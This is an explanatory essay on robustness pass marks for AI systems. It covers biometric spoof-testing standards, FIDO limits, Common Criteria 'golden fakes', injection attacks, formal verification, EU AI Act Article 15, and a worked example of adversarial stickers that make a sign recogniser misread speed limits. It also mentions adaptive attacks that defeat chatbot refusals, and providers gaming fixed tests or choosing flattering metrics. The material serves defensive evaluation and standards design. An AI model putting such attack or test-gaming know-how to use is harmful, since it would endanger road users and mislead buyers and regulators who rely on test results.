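A process requirement suits almost any AI system and doesn't go out of date when a new attack appears. It can also expose a supplier that has never considered adversarial stickers. ETSI EN 304 223 consists mostly of such requirements, including one for security testing that doesn't specify the test. But one supplier can comply after an afternoon's work and another after specialists have attacked its model for three months, and a buyer who sees only their declarations of conformity can't tell which supplier did more.

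A pass mark for robustness is useful only if the standard also specifies the test, including how hard testers must search for inputs that cause errors. In the invented figures for the sticker test, the recogniser read 97% of signs with random stickers and 68.6% of signs with computed ones. If the pass mark were 90%, it would pass with random stickers and fail with computed ones.

### Fake faces and fingerprints

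Biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies, already has a standard for testing learned systems against attackers. In a presentation attack, somebody shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph of a face or a silicone copy of a fingerprint. The detectors that look for fakes are now mostly machine-learning classifiers. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 30107-3, is the second edition of a 2017 standard on how to test them and report the results. It uses two error rates:

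attacks accepted = fakes of one type classed as genuine / all fakes of that type shown to the sensor

genuine users rejected = genuine attempts classed as fakes / all genuine attempts

Test reports abbreviate these to APCER and BPCER. If a detector accepts 12 of 150 silicone masks and rejects 20 of 1,000 genuine attempts, its APCER is 8% and its BPCER is 2%. A stricter setting would reject more masks but also more real people. Neither rate is enough on its own to judge a detector, since one that rejects everybody has an APCER of 0%.

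The Czech edition of the standard, ISO/IEC (2024), contains the detailed rules. A laboratory does not conform if it averages the rate of accepted attacks with the rate of rejected genuine users. A detector that accepts 1% of attacks and rejects 19% of genuine users has the same average, 10%, as one with those figures reversed. A bank would probably want the detector that accepts fewer attacks, and a gym the one that rejects fewer genuine members.

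For a complete system, which also checks whether the face belongs to the right person, ISO/IEC nevertheless requires a combined figure alongside the separate rates: the percentage of attacks accepted plus the percentage of genuine users rejected. In the standard's example, a system that accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of genuine users scores 65%. With a different threshold, it accepts 41% of attacks, rejects 1% of genuine users and scores 42%. The sum would make a poor pass mark for security, because the second setting gets the better, lower score despite accepting far more attacks.

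### Why each type of attack gets its own rate

Laboratories rate each type of fake separately, where a type is all the fakes made by the same method, such as silicone masks of different people. Suppose a laboratory tries four types equally often, and the detector accepts 1%, 1%, 2% and 20% of them. The average is 6%, but an attacker who finds out which type works best will use only that one, so 20% is the rate that matters.

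The average can also improve without any change to the detector. If the laboratory adds four more types and the detector accepts 1% of each, the average falls to 3.5%, while the worst case stays at 20%.

ISO/IEC gives an example with ten types of fake. One system catches every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% of all attacks. Another system detects 85% of every type. In a security analysis, the first system is worse despite its higher average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. The first system would be the better choice only if something else kept attackers from using that type.

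For security decisions, ISO/IEC therefore recommends using the success rate of the most successful type of fake within the assumed attacker's means. A laboratory could include an expensive custom mask in the figure for organised criminals but not in the one for casual thieves. Attackers who know less than the laboratory, and pick whatever is easy to make, would succeed less often than this figure suggests. Tests of image classifiers could use the same rule, with the worst kind of perturbation budget in place of the worst type of fake.

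Even the worst rate covers only the fakes that testers tried. ISO/IEC points out that a tester can easily define tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint by varying the material, thickness and moisture. Statistically sound results would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and they would not apply to the next set of new materials. Another laboratory may also get different rates for the same product, because so much depends on the testers' skill. This weakens one of the main arguments for numerical pass marks, that they let buyers compare products.

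### Who sets the limits

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to measure and report the error rates but leaves the limits to other bodies, such as the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies products for logging in and proving identity online. Accredited laboratories test each product with 14 types of fake. An attack counts as successful if the complete system accepts the fake as the person it imitates.

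The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets different limits on successful attacks for different uses. For a biometric component in a login device, at most 15% of attacks of any one type may succeed at the lower certification levels, and at most 7% at the higher ones. For a remote check that compares a selfie with an identity document, the limit is 7% for each type of attack, and the success rate over all attempts must be below 4%. A product with a 6.9% success rate for every type of attack would therefore fail.

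Test laboratories set their own limits. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) gives a limit of 1% for Level 2 of the laboratory's ISO test, which uses five types of fake with materials costing up to $300 per type. If all these programmes used the same fakes, a product that was fooled 12% of the time by the most successful type would meet FIDO's 15% limit but none of the others. A claim that a product was "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" is therefore not very informative unless the supplier also gives the limit and the result.

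The FIDO Alliance has changed its limits several times. A January 2018 draft allowed most types of fake to succeed up to 20% of the time and the rest up to 50%. The 2020 version cut the limit to 7%, and the 2021 version added an easier level with a 15% limit. In 2023, the group added deepfake videos to the tests. Pass marks can evidently keep up with new attacks if somebody maintains them.

A pass mark also differs from the risk it is meant to limit, because every test involves chance. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with one type of fake and allows up to ten successes, just under 7%. A product with a true success rate of 7% for these fakes would fail the test nearly half the time. To pass with 95% probability, it needs a true rate of about 4%. For this reason, FIDO expects suppliers to aim well below its limits.

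### The golden fake

Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, uses a much stricter rule. Evaluators first check that a detector's error rates are good enough. Then they try to build what ISO/IEC calls a "golden fake", which repeatedly gets past the detector. If they succeed within the effort allowed for that evaluation, the product fails, whatever its error rates.

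This pass mark is a level of attacker effort rather than a percentage. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, access and product knowledge it requires, and use the total to rate the attack on a scale from minimal to beyond high. A product passes at the level of effort it can resist.

The sign company could use the same rule. The recogniser would fail if a single printed sticker reliably made it read a 30 as an 80, even if 999 other stickers did nothing. The rule might be too strict to be useful for language models at present, because adaptive attacks work so well that few chatbots would pass if the attacker made more than a modest effort. A buyer would at least learn from the result not to rely on the model's refusals alone.

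### Attacks that bypass the camera

ISO/IEC 30107-3 applies only to attacks at the sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds the software a recorded or computer-generated video as if it came from the camera. A face check could reject every mask in a laboratory test and still accept such a video.

The FIDO Alliance describes defences that make an injected video hard to prepare in advance. The system might project colours onto the user's face in a random order, or ask the user to say a phrase they have not seen before. But the Alliance sets no limit on the success rate of injection attacks. The supplier has to document its protections, and the laboratory checks that the documentation meets the requirement. One certificate can therefore combine a measured result for masks with a document review for injected videos. The Alliance says later versions may include penetration tests.

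ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the ballot text for proposed standard 25456, covers how to plan a test of an injection detector. It includes tests with genuine users, so that a supplier can't do well by rejecting everybody. ISO/IEC 30107 still covers fakes shown to the sensor, so a supplier of remote face checks would need both tests, and a buyer would have to ask for both results.

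### Proofs instead of tests

A mathematical proof can cover every attack in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which are techniques for proving that a system has a certain property. For an image classifier, the property might be that no change of up to ε per pixel alters the answer for a given picture. A pass mark could require such a proof for a minimum share of the test pictures.

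In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A verification program calculates how low and how high each total can go when the attacker changes the pixels within the budget. If a unit's total stays between 0.2 and 0.8, the unit always passes it on. If the total can be anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5, the program has to consider both cases. Twenty such units give up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

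Programs avoid most of this work by calculating limits on the network's output without examining every combination. These limits can be wider than the output's true range, so a program may fail to find a proof for a picture that is in fact robust. A run can therefore end with a proof, an adversarial example or no answer in the time available.

Whether a proof is feasible depends on the perturbation budget as well as the size of the model. A larger budget leaves more units undecided, so a program may succeed on a network at ε = 1/255 and fail on the same network at 8/255. Roughly, proofs are practical for small networks and for some medium-sized image classifiers with small budgets. They are not feasible for whole language models with billions of parameters. Randomised smoothing scales to larger image classifiers but gives only a statistical guarantee.

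Researchers compare their verification programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which had eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended sets. The organisers used standard file formats for the networks and the properties, and ran the programs on hardware of equal cost. Teams had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public. A certification scheme could copy this rule to make it harder for suppliers to tune a product to the test.

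The work grows quickly when the proofs have to cover stickers. On a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, a square sticker of 14 by 14 pixels covers just under 5% of the area and fits in 51 × 51 = 2,601 positions. If the sign company proves each position separately for 1,000 photographs, it needs about 2.6 million proofs. If each proof takes one minute, a single computer would need almost five years, and the proofs would cover only square stickers aligned with the pixels.

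### What Article 15 leaves undefined

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret "robustness" as concerning accidental errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" as covering resistance to deliberate attacks. On this reading, adversarial examples fall under the Act's cybersecurity requirement.

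The two paragraphs also differ in strictness. A system has to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks, with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the requirement for attacks is slightly weaker because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own mistakes. They also conclude that the Act doesn't require complete protection. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the remaining risk has to be acceptable.

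The law leaves several other questions open:

- Systems must perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but the Act doesn't define consistent performance or how to measure it. Researchers often use the variance of a score over time, and somebody would still have to decide how much variance is too much.
- "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues read it as flaws that let an attacker exploit weaknesses specific to AI.
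- The provider chooses the accuracy metric.
- The requirements apply to whole systems, while most research measures models. Nolte and colleagues think providers have to assess each component and then combine the results, but the Act has no method for doing so.

Letting providers choose the metric could greatly affect how robust their models appear. Researchers often measure robustness by how far accuracy falls under attack. Suppose one model falls from 95% to 70% and another from 60% to 50%. The second model loses 10 points instead of 25, so by this measure it is more robust, although it gets fewer attacked inputs right. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the metric that makes its model look best.

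They want standards and Commission guidelines to define the required level of robustness, but leave specific thresholds to future work. The law sets no numerical thresholds but leaves room for them, since Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

### For and against a number

Supporters of numerical thresholds want results that others can compare and enforce. A market authority would struggle to prove that a provider's protection was not "appropriate", but it can retest a product and show, for example, that 12% of attacks succeeded when the limit was 7%. The draft European standard prEN 18282 is meant to provide "objective criteria", and a numerical threshold is the most obvious way to do that.

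In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for measurable standards, drawing on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They argue that cost or a lack of capacity can delay the adoption of a technical fix even where one exists, so they call for technical standards with "measurable security baselines", which would give buyers something definite to demand.

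Gekker and colleagues give testing methods more weight than thresholds in their rankings. Specifications for high-quality red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh for importance. Technical standards as such were not among the ten most important priorities. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and audits, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. Independent reviewers checked the paper for this bias. The conflict of interest is still a reason to look for support from people who would have to pay for the audits, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

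Opponents of thresholds can point out that results quickly go out of date. If the pass mark were 75% robust accuracy, the MeanSparse classifier would have passed until somebody designed an attack for it, and failed afterwards. A proof of robustness does not go out of date for the changes to the input that it covers, but sets of changes simple enough for proofs tend to leave out attacks such as stickers.

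A fixed test also encourages developers to train for it. Gemini's results against a fixed set of attacks improved greatly, but adaptive attacks still worked. Secret test sets help, but a developer who fails repeatedly will learn something about them. Developers would find it harder to prepare for an independent tester who designs new attacks for each product, though two testers may then reach different results.

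A standard could set different limits for a CV scorer and a sign recogniser, as FIDO does for a phone login and a remote identity check. This would address opponents' further objection that no single number suits every use. Somebody would still have to choose each limit, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks does not recommend how much risk to tolerate.

The biometric example favours keeping the test method and the pass mark in separate documents. ISO/IEC 30107-3 has had two editions since 2017, while FIDO changed its limits in 2020 and again in 2021. A pass mark inside a harmonised European standard would be harder to update. prEN 18282 is already behind schedule, and products that met an outdated limit could keep their presumption of conformity until somebody revised the standard. However, a separate scheme needs an organisation to run it and laboratories to do the tests. The large login device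 industry can pay for this, but CV scorers have no obvious equivalent of FIDO.

The carmaker can build a small version of such a scheme into its contract:

- An independent laboratory computes new stickers for every delivered version, with full knowledge of the model.
- The recogniser misreads at most 10% of signs for the worst type of sticker on an agreed list.
- It misreads at most 2% of signs without stickers.
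- A printed sticker that repeatedly makes the car exceed the speed limit counts as a failure, whatever the percentages.
- Both companies review the list and the limits every year.

The recogniser in the invented sticker test misread 31.4% of the signs, so it would fail a 10% limit. The laboratory can establish that, but not whether 10% would be safe enough. That depends on how often stickers appear, what the car does after a misreading and how much harm the carmaker is willing to accept responsibility for.
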